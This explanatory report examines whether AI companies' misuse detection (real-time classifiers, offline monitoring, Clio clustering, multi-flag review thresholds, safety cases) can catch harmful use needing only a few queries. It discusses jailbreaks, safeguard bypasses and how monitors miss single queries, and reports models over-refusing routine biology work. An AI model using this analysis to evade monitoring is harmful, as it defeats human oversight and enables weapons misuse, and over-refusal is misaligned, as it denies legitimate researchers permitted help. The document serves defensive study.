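# AI misuse that takes only a few queries, and whether detection can catch it

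## How do AI companies look for misuse, and which methods depend on volume?

Companies that run AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude forbid uses including weapons development, fraud and hacking, and they monitor their services for violations. Much of this monitoring is aggregate detection, which means any method that needs many events before it shows anything. For example, a company can notice repeated warnings on one account, a sudden burst of traffic, or a few hundred near-identical conversations.

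Low-volume misuse is harmful use that needs only one or a few answers from a model. For example, someone with most of a weapons project worked out might lack a single step, and an intruder might want one working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Volume is counted in queries, and a query is one message from a user to a model. This count can be misleading, because a model working as an agent (running programs and tools by itself) can turn one query into thousands of model calls.

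A user who asks a model for help almost every day for months, sharing plans, failed attempts, data and drafts, gives the company hundreds of chances to notice misuse. Another user who already has the skills and materials may ask one question, get the answer and never come back. The company then has a single chance to notice, and to prevent the harm rather than learn of it later, it has to detect the misuse before the model's answer goes out.

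Two cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) roughly illustrate this contrast. Anthropic, which develops Claude, found a researcher who had sent thousands of messages over several weeks to plan experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. It also found a customer of an unauthorised reseller who had Claude draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic does not assert that either researcher meant harm. The evidence it lists in the orthopoxvirus case is mostly about the reseller: a throwaway email address, proxies shared with a banned group of accounts, and tens of thousands of messages sent within days for more than a dozen customers. If the customer had used their own ordinary account for that hour, Anthropic would have had much less to find.

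These two cases also show that message counts are a poor guide to uplift, meaning how much an AI model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with the other tools available. The influenza researcher used only Anthropic's weakest class of models, and Anthropic judged the help limited and mainly clerical. The one-hour application came from Opus 5, a far stronger model, which supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan.

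### The layers a query passes through

The model itself is the first safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still answering neutral questions about history or the news. The model can refuse on the basis of a single message, but the user can still reword the request and try again.

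Some of those attempts are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. In Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the main worry is the universal jailbreak, which unlocks detailed and accurate answers to most dangerous questions in a field. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour or answer. The daily user needs something close to a universal jailbreak, because one that works for a single question is of little use for the next. The one-answer user can manage with a narrow jailbreak, which is easier to find. In a contest that Anthropic ran against an early filter, 339 people got past it on the first question and four got past it on all eight.

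Companies back up the model's own refusals with real-time classifiers, automated filters that scan messages and answers as they appear and can block them. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, these classifiers are Claude models prompted or specially trained for the job, and the company can run several at once, each looking for one type of harm. OpenAI also lists classifiers among its automated tools, along with reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material.

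A classifier can act on one message. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on gain-of-function work (altering an organism to give it new or stronger properties) with the chikungunya virus. Whether a classifier acts depends on what its designers trained it to stop and which traffic the company runs it on. Anthropic says the orthopoxvirus application was not blocked because the research was dual-use and focused explicitly on weakening the virus. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on traffic from contractors for eleven months, until April of that year, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

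Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of dangerous queries that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless queries that it flags by mistake. A filter that catches 80 of 100 dangerous queries has a recall of 80 per cent; if it also flags 50 of 10,000 harmless ones, its false positive rate is 0.5 per cent. Engineers can usually raise recall by making a filter flag queries more readily, but it then flags more harmless ones too. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found in *Clio* that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and advice on job applications.

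Offline monitoring analyses stored conversations after the model has answered. Nobody is waiting for a reply at this stage, so the company can use larger and slower classifiers, and Anthropic says this is why they can outperform the real-time ones. Offline monitoring can flag a single conversation or look for patterns across many thousands, but either way the user already has the answer. It also can't analyse conversations from organisations with zero-retention agreements, because the provider doesn't keep them. The platform behind the chikungunya request used a zero-retention service to hide its content.

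When an automated system flags an account or a conversation, trained staff at OpenAI assess the message, the conversation around it, and any relevant behaviour over time. One flag can be enough to prompt this review, and a flag is usually required. For child sexual exploitation, OpenAI says that expert review occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse. Unless another user reports the misuse, human reviewers cannot make up for a detector's poor recall, because they never see the cases it misses.

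The chikungunya case shows that following up a small signal can uncover a larger operation. The classifier had already blocked every exchange connected with the application, but Anthropic's staff noticed that the work was to take place at a military research institute and investigated further. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Staff started with a blocked request and found the pattern afterwards, whereas aggregate detection starts with the pattern.

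AI companies may ban a user after one violation or after several. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, a policy page updated in May 2026, lists the severity of a violation and any past or repeat violations as factors in the decision. OpenAI says it has zero tolerance for users seeking help to commit violence, and it tries to close their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic has been more lenient with lesser offences. Tamkin and colleagues note that it generally does not remove an account for a single violation of its rule against sexually explicit material.

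Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Those figures cover every kind of breach, including use from unsupported countries, so they reveal almost nothing about how many dangerous users the company caught. Banned users can also return, as the operator of the chikungunya platform did within days. A ban at least interrupts a daily user's project, but it has little effect on someone who already has the one answer they came for.

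Referral to the police is the last and rarest step. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It keeps its criteria flexible because a user may never mention the target, the means and the timing together. The test doesn't require a long record, so a single explicit threat could meet it, but a technical question with no stated purpose probably could not.

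### Why companies aggregate at all

Most of these layers can act on one message, but companies also put much effort into finding patterns, mainly because single messages are ambiguous. Dual-use requests, which could serve either legitimate or harmful work, are common in biology and computer security. Anthropic describes a Russian procurement manager who used Claude to find suppliers and draft quotation requests for goods with military uses. Anthropic says each request seemed "individually mundane". The purpose became clear from briefings the same user wrote for a director, which described the routes as a way around European trade controls.

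Sophisticated users exploit this ambiguity. Anthropic observes that openly malicious users are often less capable, since capable ones know that the company is looking and keep a plausible innocent explanation ready. In two further cases, both involving research on toxins, the biological classifier let most of the work pass, as intended, because it was built to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concluded that it could offer its strongest biological capabilities safely only through trusted access, meaning fewer restrictions for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. This implies that the text of a request often does not contain enough information to judge it, however good the filter.

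AI companies also receive far more messages than any human team could read. Tamkin and colleagues put Claude's traffic in 2024 at millions of messages a day, and they add that reviewing them is repetitive and sometimes distressing. Even a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 10,000 mistaken flags from ten million harmless messages. One way to reduce the number of cases to a manageable level is to wait until an account has collected several flags before reviewing it.

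Privacy also limits monitoring. Both companies restrict who may open a user's conversations, and a system that reports on groups works without a person reading most users' conversations. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an overview from an industry body of leading developers, lists privacy among the difficulties of monitoring users over time, along with the fact that legitimate researchers can also look suspicious.

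### Counting flags, measuring volume, linking accounts

The simplest form of aggregate detection counts the flags on each account. One flag on a virology question could be a student's homework or a classifier's mistake, but ten flags in a month on related questions are harder to explain innocently. The Frontier Model Forum describes the aim as finding users who systematically gather weapons-related information even though no individual prompt sets off a filter. A user who needs only one answer produces one flag, or none if the classifier misses the query.

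Companies can detect unusual volume without judging content. In April 2026 Anthropic found a studio in China that used Claude to run fake personas on dating apps, with roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. A larger campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba and describes as an attempt to copy Claude's reasoning, peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. On the busiest day, that averaged fewer than 860 exchanges per account, which is heavy use but perhaps plausible for an automated customer.

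The third technique is to link accounts that belong to one operator through shared infrastructure, payment details or working habits. This reveals volume that the operator has spread across accounts. It can also connect a suspicious account to others that look innocent. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers building software for a military drone swarm, and eight of those accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

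OpenAI also says that it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. The cases it publishes fit that description. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) lists romance scammers, accounts posing as law firms, and influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, all of which need a steady supply of text. These cases are weak evidence that low-volume misuse is rare, because companies can report only the misuse they have found, and these methods find high-volume misuse.

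### Clio and the single conversation

Clustering can find patterns that nobody thought to look for. The most publicly detailed example is Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024 and may have changed since. Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. A small Claude model summarises each one in a sentence or two, leaving out personal details. A second program converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the lists into k groups by assigning each to the nearest group centre. Finally, a stronger Claude model names and describes each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

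Clustering works well on coordinated abuse. Clio found a large cluster of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Another cluster revealed accounts using the same complex prompt for sexual role-play with Claude. Staff review the accounts before any enforcement, so a cluster alone does not lead to a ban.

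In its ordinary, privacy-preserving form, Clio hides rare cases by design. It discards any cluster that falls below a minimum number of accounts and conversations, so that nobody can pick out an individual. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a cluster too small to keep. In safety investigations, authorised staff can trace results back to accounts, and Anthropic turns the minimums off, so they shouldn't be blamed for missed misuse.

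Even so, Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". Clio could miss such a conversation at several steps. The conversation may not be in the random sample. If it is, k-means assigns it to the nearest group, even if it fits none of them. The model that names the group is given 50 of its summaries, chosen at random, and is told to write a name that reflects most of them rather than one or two.

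Averaging makes a single harmful conversation even harder to find. For one analysis, Claude scored each conversation from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely concerning), and the researchers compared clusters by their mean score. In a cluster of 100 conversations, the size they assumed when estimating costs, one 5 among ninety-nine 1s gives a mean of 1.04. Their published chart left out clusters with a mean below 1.75 to keep it legible, so this cluster would not have appeared.

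Clio's validation tests also do not show whether it can detect misuse that takes only a few queries. Clio put invented conversations on concerning subjects in the right category 84 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for ordinary subjects. But the concerning set held 19,488 conversations on 18 topics, more than a thousand per topic, and no test covered a topic with only one conversation.

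An analyst can improve the odds of finding a rare conversation by narrowing the sample first. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had a model label each conversation by whether it concerned American politics, then clustered only those labeled yes. A similar screen for a dangerous subject would make a rare conversation a much larger share of what remains. But then the screen, rather than the clustering, finds the conversation, and it judges each one separately, as a classifier does.

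Tamkin and colleagues declined to publish the value of k, explaining that anyone who knew it could work out the volume below which coordinated behaviour would probably not form its own cluster. A single conversation is below that volume for any plausible value of k.

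## How does the chance of being caught change with the number of queries?

Even a detector that misses most dangerous queries can catch a persistent user, because each query gives it another chance. Suppose the detector's recall is r, so it flags any given dangerous query with probability r and misses it with probability 1 − r. If each query is a separate trial, like another toss of the same weighted coin, the chance of missing two queries is (1 − r) × (1 − r), and the chance of missing all n of them is (1 − r)^n. The chance of at least one flag is the remainder:

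1 − (1 − r)^n

In a 2024 post for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, Ryan Greenblatt applied this reasoning to biological weapons. He imagined a company that sells access to a model with strong biological knowledge and can afford to have people read the most suspicious 0.1 per cent of queries. He assumed that the company's automated monitors would flag only 5 per cent of a competent attacker's dangerous queries for reading and, for simplicity, that the attacker needs 100 such queries. The chance that none is flagged is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, so the company would catch the attacker about 99.4 per cent of the time.

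That result depends heavily on the assumption of 100 queries. The same monitors would catch only 23 per cent of people who needed five queries, and 5 per cent of people who needed one. Greenblatt thought the number needed was probably in the hundreds or thousands. In a footnote, he considered a model whose occasional very good answers would make 1 to 30 queries dangerous. He doubted that such answers would help a bioterrorist much, but added that this "might be a crux".

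Solving the formula for recall shows that a company needs a recall of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) to have a 95 per cent chance of flagging at least one of n queries.

| Dangerous queries | Chance of a flag at 5% recall | Recall needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 14% | 63% |
| 5 | 23% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 30 | 79% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 3% |

When n is large, the required recall is roughly 3 divided by n, so halving the number of queries about doubles it. With a single query, the detector has only one chance, so it needs 95 per cent recall, even against someone who is trying to avoid it. A filter's recall may be much higher on plainly worded test questions than on the same questions reworded by a careful attacker.

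### Why companies wait for several flags

The calculation so far counts one flag as a catch. But harmless messages produce flags too, and they far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 1 million accounts each send 10 harmless messages, and the detector has a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Each account then has a chance of 1 − 0.999^10, or just under 1 per cent, of getting at least one false flag, so a company that acted on one flag would act against about 10,000 innocent accounts. If it waited for two flags, it would act against about 45, and if it waited for three, roughly one innocent account in every eight million.

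Waiting for three flags before reviewing an account only slightly reduces the company's chance of catching a persistent user. At 5 per cent recall, someone who sends 100 dangerous queries still has an 88 per cent chance of collecting at least three flags, while someone who sends 10 has about a 1 per cent chance. Someone who sends only two can never trigger a review, even if the detector flags both, though a real-time classifier might still block the answers.

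The chance that a flag is correct depends on how common misuse is in the traffic (the base rate). *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on testing defences against impersonation and fraud, gives an example in which 0.1 per cent of 100,000 interactions are attacks. A defence that stops 90 per cent of the attacks and wrongly interrupts 0.1 per cent of the harmless interactions makes 90 correct interventions and about 100 mistaken ones, so 47.4 per cent of its interventions are correct. If one interaction in a million were an attack, the same defence would raise about 1,100 false flags for every correct one.

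Tests of detectors often don't show this problem, because they use similar numbers of harmful and harmless examples. *SITO* (2026), which evaluates a commercial moderation service in English and Ukrainian, therefore estimates how many flags would be correct if 1, 5 or 10 per cent of messages were harmful. Even 1 per cent is surely far above the share of weapons queries in a general chatbot's traffic.

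At Greenblatt's company, one flag is enough to trigger a review, and a person reads every flagged query before anyone bans the user. At ten minutes each, the 10,000 false flags in the example above would take about 1,700 hours to read, or around one person's working year. A specialist biology service with a modest number of customers could pay for that, and Greenblatt suggests charging its customers more. A general chatbot that handles hundreds of times as many messages would need hundreds of reviewers with the right expertise, or a much lower false positive rate.

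A company can tolerate many more mistakes when a flag only blocks an answer. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with unusually strong biological and hacking skills. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* estimated that the model's safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. In the example above, a 0.1 per cent false positive rate over 10 messages would interrupt about 1 per cent of sessions. Anthropic's figure includes correct triggers as well as false ones, but the company deliberately accepted many false ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that Anthropic's classifiers block anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The user loses little, because a less capable Claude model answers instead. If Anthropic banned people on the same evidence, it would lose many legitimate customers.

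False positive rates also depend on what a company chooses to forbid. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60 per cent fewer false positives than before. Part of that drop comes from a change in the rules rather than a more accurate filter, because Anthropic now lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities.

The three-flag calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that false flags fall on accounts at random. In practice they cluster on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Suppose half of the 10,000 false flags fall on 1,000 biologists, so that each of their harmless messages has a 50 per cent chance of being flagged. The overall false positive rate is still 0.1 per cent, but about 945 of the biologists now collect three or more flags from ten messages, compared with an expected 0.1 innocent accounts if the flags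 were random. Biologists are also the profession that a company watching for biological weapons most needs to judge correctly.

Fable 5 is a strong example of this clustering. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026), so a biologist who asked ten questions could expect close to ten flags, whatever their purpose. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut these interruptions by about 85 per cent in its tests, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so a working virologist will normally have a long record of flags. The company could require more flags before it reviews such accounts, but a virologist with bad intentions could then ask even more questions before being reviewed.

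### When the same person escapes every time

The formula also treats every query as a fresh trial, and this can make detection look much better than it is. An attacker who has found a way past the detector will probably use it again. Suppose a share q of attackers have a method that always works, while the detector flags everyone else's queries independently with recall r. The chance of catching an attacker picked at random is then:

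(1 − q) × (1 − (1 − r)^n)

As n grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the product approaches 1 − q. If one attacker in ten has such a method, the company can catch at most 90 per cent of attackers, however many queries they send. With Greenblatt's 5 per cent recall for the other nine, the chance of catching an attacker within 100 queries is 89.5 per cent, compared with 99.4 per cent if no attacker had such a method.

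Average recall doesn't show whether a detector's misses are correlated. If a detector flags 10 per cent of the queries from half of attackers and none from the other half, its average recall is 5 per cent, as in Greenblatt's example. But after 100 queries each, it has caught almost everyone in the first half and nobody in the second, or about 50 per cent overall. If each attacker sends only one query, it catches 5 per cent, the same as a detector with uncorrelated misses. Correlated misses therefore weaken the main defence against persistent users but don't change the already low chance of catching someone after one query.

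Some evidence suggests that misses are correlated. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports a test by the biotechnology company LatchBio of 16 combinations of AI models and the software that runs them. The models often refused routine biology tasks but failed to recognise many concealed threats. LatchBio attributes this to refusals depending more on a request's wording than on the biology behind it. The test measured refusals rather than a separate detector's flags, but a detector with the same weakness would miss a well-disguised project at every step.

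The size of q depends on how much the attacker needs. For someone with hundreds of varied questions, only a universal jailbreak, or something close to one, always works. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found one for Fable 5, though it thought that no model could be made fully robust. For someone with one question, q includes everyone who has a narrow jailbreak that covers it, and Anthropic expects people to find some narrow jailbreaks. The results of Anthropic's filter contest also suggest that q is much larger for one question than for eight, although some people may have stopped trying after the first.

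A company can reduce q once it learns about a method. After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic judged that the original bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which weaker models could do as well. The company could fix the problem because the researchers had reported it. An attacker who uses a private method only once gives the company much less chance to learn of it.

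Related messages can also make detection easier, if the detector reads them together. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this on simulated conversations in which a user splits a harmful task into between three and thirteen innocent-looking requests, with a median of seven. When each monitor was allowed to flag up to 10 per cent of harmless conversations, one that read only the AI agent's current message flagged 78 per cent of the harmful conversations, and one that read the whole conversation so far flagged 96 per cent. The second monitor loses this advantage when a user asks one question in a new conversation, because there are no earlier messages to read.

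These percentages are per conversation, so they can't be used in the formula as the recall for a single query. The 10 per cent false positive rate allowed here is a hundred times the rate in Greenblatt's example, and a company that had to review one in ten harmless conversations would probably give up. A single AI model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the results of their actions, so real attackers may be harder to catch.

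### Caught at all, or caught in time

A flag can prevent uplift only if the company can act on it before the attacker receives the last answer they need, though a later flag may still help the police. Suppose that reviewing a flag and closing the account takes as long as the user needs to send 20 more queries. If they need 100 queries, the flag has to come in the first 80, and at 5 per cent recall the chance of that is 98 per cent. If they need 25, it has to come in the first five, and the chance drops to 23 per cent. Someone who needs 20 or fewer will always finish before the account is closed.

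Greenblatt suggests pausing users who have many queries waiting for review until reviewers catch up. This shortens the delay for persistent users but does little about occasional ones.

Real-time blocking removes the delay, but a blocked user can reword the question and try again. If a filter blocks 95 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 14 per cent over three attempts and 40 per cent over ten. A company that closes an account at the first block limits the risk to 5 per cent, while one that waits for three blocks accepts a 14 per cent risk. The flag threshold therefore matters even for a user who needs only one answer, because it determines how many times they can try.

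Pramod and colleagues measured when monitors first flagged harmful conversations. For each conversation, they marked a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the overall goal. Most monitors flagged between 78 and 96 per cent of the conversations in which a user had split up a harmful task, but the first flag fell inside the window in only 14 to 50 per cent.

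Almost all of the badly timed flags came too early, before the window opened, often in response to preparatory steps. For a company trying to prevent harm, an early flag is much better than a late one, provided there is enough evidence to act on. The researchers examined 21 early flags and found one where nothing harmful had yet appeared in the conversation. When they counted flags up to four messages before the window as well timed, the scores of the five monitors they compared rose by 14 to 27 percentage points.

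The monitors also raised alarms when there was no harm left to prevent. The researchers copied the harmful conversations and changed the copies so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. When told to judge the agent's actions, most of the AI models used as monitors still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these copies. A company might want to know about such users, but it shouldn't count those flags as attacks the monitor stopped.

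### What if many people try?

Even if each attacker has a 99.4 per cent chance of being caught, when 200 people make independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets all 100 answers is 1 − 0.994^200, or about 70 per cent. That person might still fail to build a weapon, so 70 per cent is not the chance of an attack.

Greenblatt raises this objection himself and replies that the company would act before 200 people had tried. He proposes that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models, the company must either shut down the biology service or make its monitoring substantially more reliable. This is a strong reply at 99.4 per cent detection. If attempts come one after another and each catch leads to an investigation, the company reaches its fourth investigation after about four attempts, and the chance that someone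 has already got through is only about 2 per cent.

The reply becomes much weaker when attackers need fewer queries, because the catches that should warn the company come too slowly. If attackers need five queries each and the company catches 23 per cent of those attackers, about 14 will have got through on average by the fourth catch. If they need one query each, about 76 will have got through by then. A company that saw one or two investigations might think attempts were rare when it was missing nearly all of them.

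Companies can suspend a service at short notice. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after learning of the Amazon report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The warning came from researchers testing the safeguards, so it didn't depend on a series of investigations. For misuse that takes only a few queries, such tests may be the only way to get a warning early enough.

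### From evasion effort to a risk estimate

In Greenblatt's example, a confirmed catch ends the attempt because the company knows its customers' identities and reports those it catches. Where people can open new accounts, a ban mostly delays them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures safeguards by how much they slow an attacker down. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one concerns an imaginary company and an attacker with little relevant experience, less than $30,000, and at least two weeks to spend on the attempt.

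The company first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents what such an attacker would need. It then pays a red team, people who attack a system to test it, to get those requests answered. It scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each tester that relates the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

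Constant bans would disrupt this work, so testers keep their accounts. Instead, the company tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team determines the size of the penalty by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use. The company then combines the testers' curves and extends them to estimate E(k), the total time an attacker would need to get k requests past the safeguards.

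An "uplift model" turns this time into risk. Experts estimate how likely a novice is to succeed after t days of work with no AI model, which can be written N(t), and with an unrestricted AI model, U(t). They also estimate Q, the number of useful requests a novice would make per day. Without safeguards, k requests take k/Q days. With safeguards they take E(k) days longer, but the attacker ends up with the same knowledge and so the same chance of success. If G(t) is the chance of success with a safeguarded model, then:

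G(k/Q + E(k)) = U(k/Q)

Safeguards thus move each point on the success curve to a later date. Many attackers will give up before then, so the experts also estimate how long people would be willing to spend. Annual risk is the number of attempts per year, multiplied by the damage from a success and by the average chance of success across those lengths of time. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model. (The paper's equation for the risk with no model contains the success curve for the unrestricted one, apparently a misprint.)

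As an invented example, suppose ten people attempt an attack each year, and half would give up after 30 days and half after 100. Without an AI model, each has a 1 per cent chance of success, which gives 0.1 expected successes a year. With an unrestricted model, anyone who gets 100 answers over 20 days has a 10 per cent chance, which gives 1 expected success. If safeguards add 60 days, including 20 spent replacing banned accounts, the work takes 80 days. The less patient half give up at 30 days and keep their 1 per cent chance, so expected successes fall to 0.55. This halves the model's uplift, from 0.9 expected successes to 0.45. If safeguards added 120 days, nobody would finish and the uplift would be zero.

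Suppose the project still takes 20 days, but only one of the attacker's requests is dangerous and getting it past the safeguards takes three days. All ten people finish by day 23, before even the less patient half would give up. The expected number of successes returns to 1, the same as without safeguards. Bans add no time either, because the imaginary company suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests and bans it only if they continue. The company also retrains its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, which helps against a user who has to come back the next day.

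The model can still produce a low risk estimate when one query is enough, but the estimate then depends entirely on E(1), the time needed to get a single request past the safeguards. If that took 90 days, nobody in the example would finish. But E(1) is difficult to measure for the right request. The testers may begin with the easiest requests, which makes their results cautious as long as the experts' set contains the request that matters. If that request is missing, the curve may contain no information about it. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a representative set is hard to write when there are many routes to harm.

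They also state that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that the company can choose values that err on the side of caution. One assumption is that the number of attempts per year stays fixed. This seems particularly doubtful when one answer is enough, since an easier project might tempt more people to try.

The final part of the safety case covers the response to new jailbreaks. The company keeps testing its safeguards after release, and if the estimated risk is on course to exceed its limit, the company has a month to strengthen them or restrict access. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that worked on the paper, suggests a bounty for reported jailbreaks as one way to keep the estimate current.

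Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month is fast enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to exceed the limit, which left the company time to react. Risk rose slowly because the simulated attackers needed a long time to use the model's help, so most were still partway through when the company responded. If a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a month would be too slow. The researchers concede that their safety case is "difficult to justify" where a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave threats that develop this quickly as an open question.

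## How many queries would it take to help someone build a biological or chemical weapon?

Nobody has measured how many queries it would take. Published estimates range from dozens to thousands and rest on judgements about how a weapons project would go. They mainly cover a person or small group without specialist training who wants to make a weapon that already exists. A trained biologist might need much less help.

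### The published estimates

Greenblatt's figure of hundreds or thousands of queries assumes that a few people, none of them leading experts, want to make a biological weapon and keep getting stuck. They turn to a model because human experts would refuse to help them. Greenblatt assumed they would need the equivalent of many hours of advice rather than five minutes, though he said he is not a biosecurity expert and did not know whether this was right. His main reason was that he could not see how a model would answer a very broad question well at the first attempt, so the user would have to go back and forth with it.

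Anthropic's estimate is lower. In May 2025 it wrote that non-experts would probably need dozens of queries over weeks, if not months. It had consulted specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte and at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, and drawn on an expert workshop that the Frontier Model Forum ran. Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models private, so outsiders cannot check how it got from the steps of a project to a number of queries. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, repeated the estimate, except that it concerned projects that take months instead of weeks to months.

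Whether an attacker needs dozens or hundreds of queries matters a good deal for detection. At 5 per cent recall, someone who sends 36 dangerous queries has an 84 per cent chance of setting off at least one flag, but only a 27 per cent chance of setting off at least three. Someone who sends 300 is almost certain to set off at least three. A company that waits for several flags before it reviews an account is therefore assuming that an attacker needs a number of queries closer to Greenblatt's figure than to Anthropic's.

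Neither estimate precisely defines a query, and a user can put ten questions into one message or spread one question over ten. The length of time in Anthropic's estimate is probably more reliable than the number of queries, because writing longer messages doesn't make experiments finish sooner.

According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic published a second Risk Report in August 2026 and still held that sustained use raises the risk more than one-off use. One reason it gave was that its models' poor strategic judgement limits what a person could get from a single interaction. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It made this correction because the February report had overlooked eleven months in which its biological classifiers had not run on contractors' traffic,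 a reason unrelated to the number of queries.

The estimate influenced how Anthropic judged that lapse. The Next Web reports that the company thought it very unlikely that the missing filters had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the contractors' conversations were short. But roughly 50,000 people had produced about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each, and someone can get months of help through short conversations by starting a new one for every problem. Anthropic had better evidence from searching the transcripts, where it found no clearly concerning misuse.

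### Why a project might take many queries

Anthropic's main argument is that someone who works on a complex project for months would gain more from a model they can keep consulting than from one conversation, because they will meet difficulties they could not have asked about at the start. This comparison gives a company good reason to worry about persistent users first, but it doesn't show how much a single conversation could help.

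Errors in written plans support the argument. In a trial that Deloitte designed for Anthropic, experts with PhD-level training wrote a step-by-step procedure for a difficult virology task. Procedures written with Opus 4.6, the company's strongest public model in February 2026, averaged 5.6 critical failures, well above the 1.8 at which Anthropic was willing to rule out serious concern. An attacker with such a procedure would have to hit each mistake in the laboratory, tell the model what happened, and try again. If each mistake took three or four exchanges to fix, fixing them would add about 20 queries.

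Greenblatt mentions Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, as a group that may have got stuck in this way. In 1995 its members released a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50. They could have killed hundreds and potentially thousands if they had carried out their original plan, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article based on interviews with biosecurity researchers. The cult was organised and skilled enough to produce the weapon but failed at delivery because, as the researcher David Manheim puts it, its members had not worked out where and how to release it.

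So a group that succeeds at one stage of a project can still fail at the next, and a model that helped only with production would have left Aum with the same problem. Yet most AI safety tests cover production. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that the operational side of such weapons is less well understood. An estimate of the number of queries that covers only laboratory work could be too low for a novice, who also has to plan everything else, and much too high for a group that has already finished that work.

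Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, which she considers too few to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people. American universities alone award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet attacks remain extremely rare, so most people with the relevant knowledge don't want to use it this way. If lack of knowledge is seldom the obstacle, even thousands of answers would change little for most would-be attackers.

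### Can a model teach hands-on skill?

Much of the disagreement among experts is about tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. A student can know the textbooks and still contaminate a sample, or fail to see why an experiment has gone wrong. Anthropic gives three reasons why it cannot confidently estimate real-world risk from its test results: this disagreement, how little it knows about who the attackers would be, and the need to test its models on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

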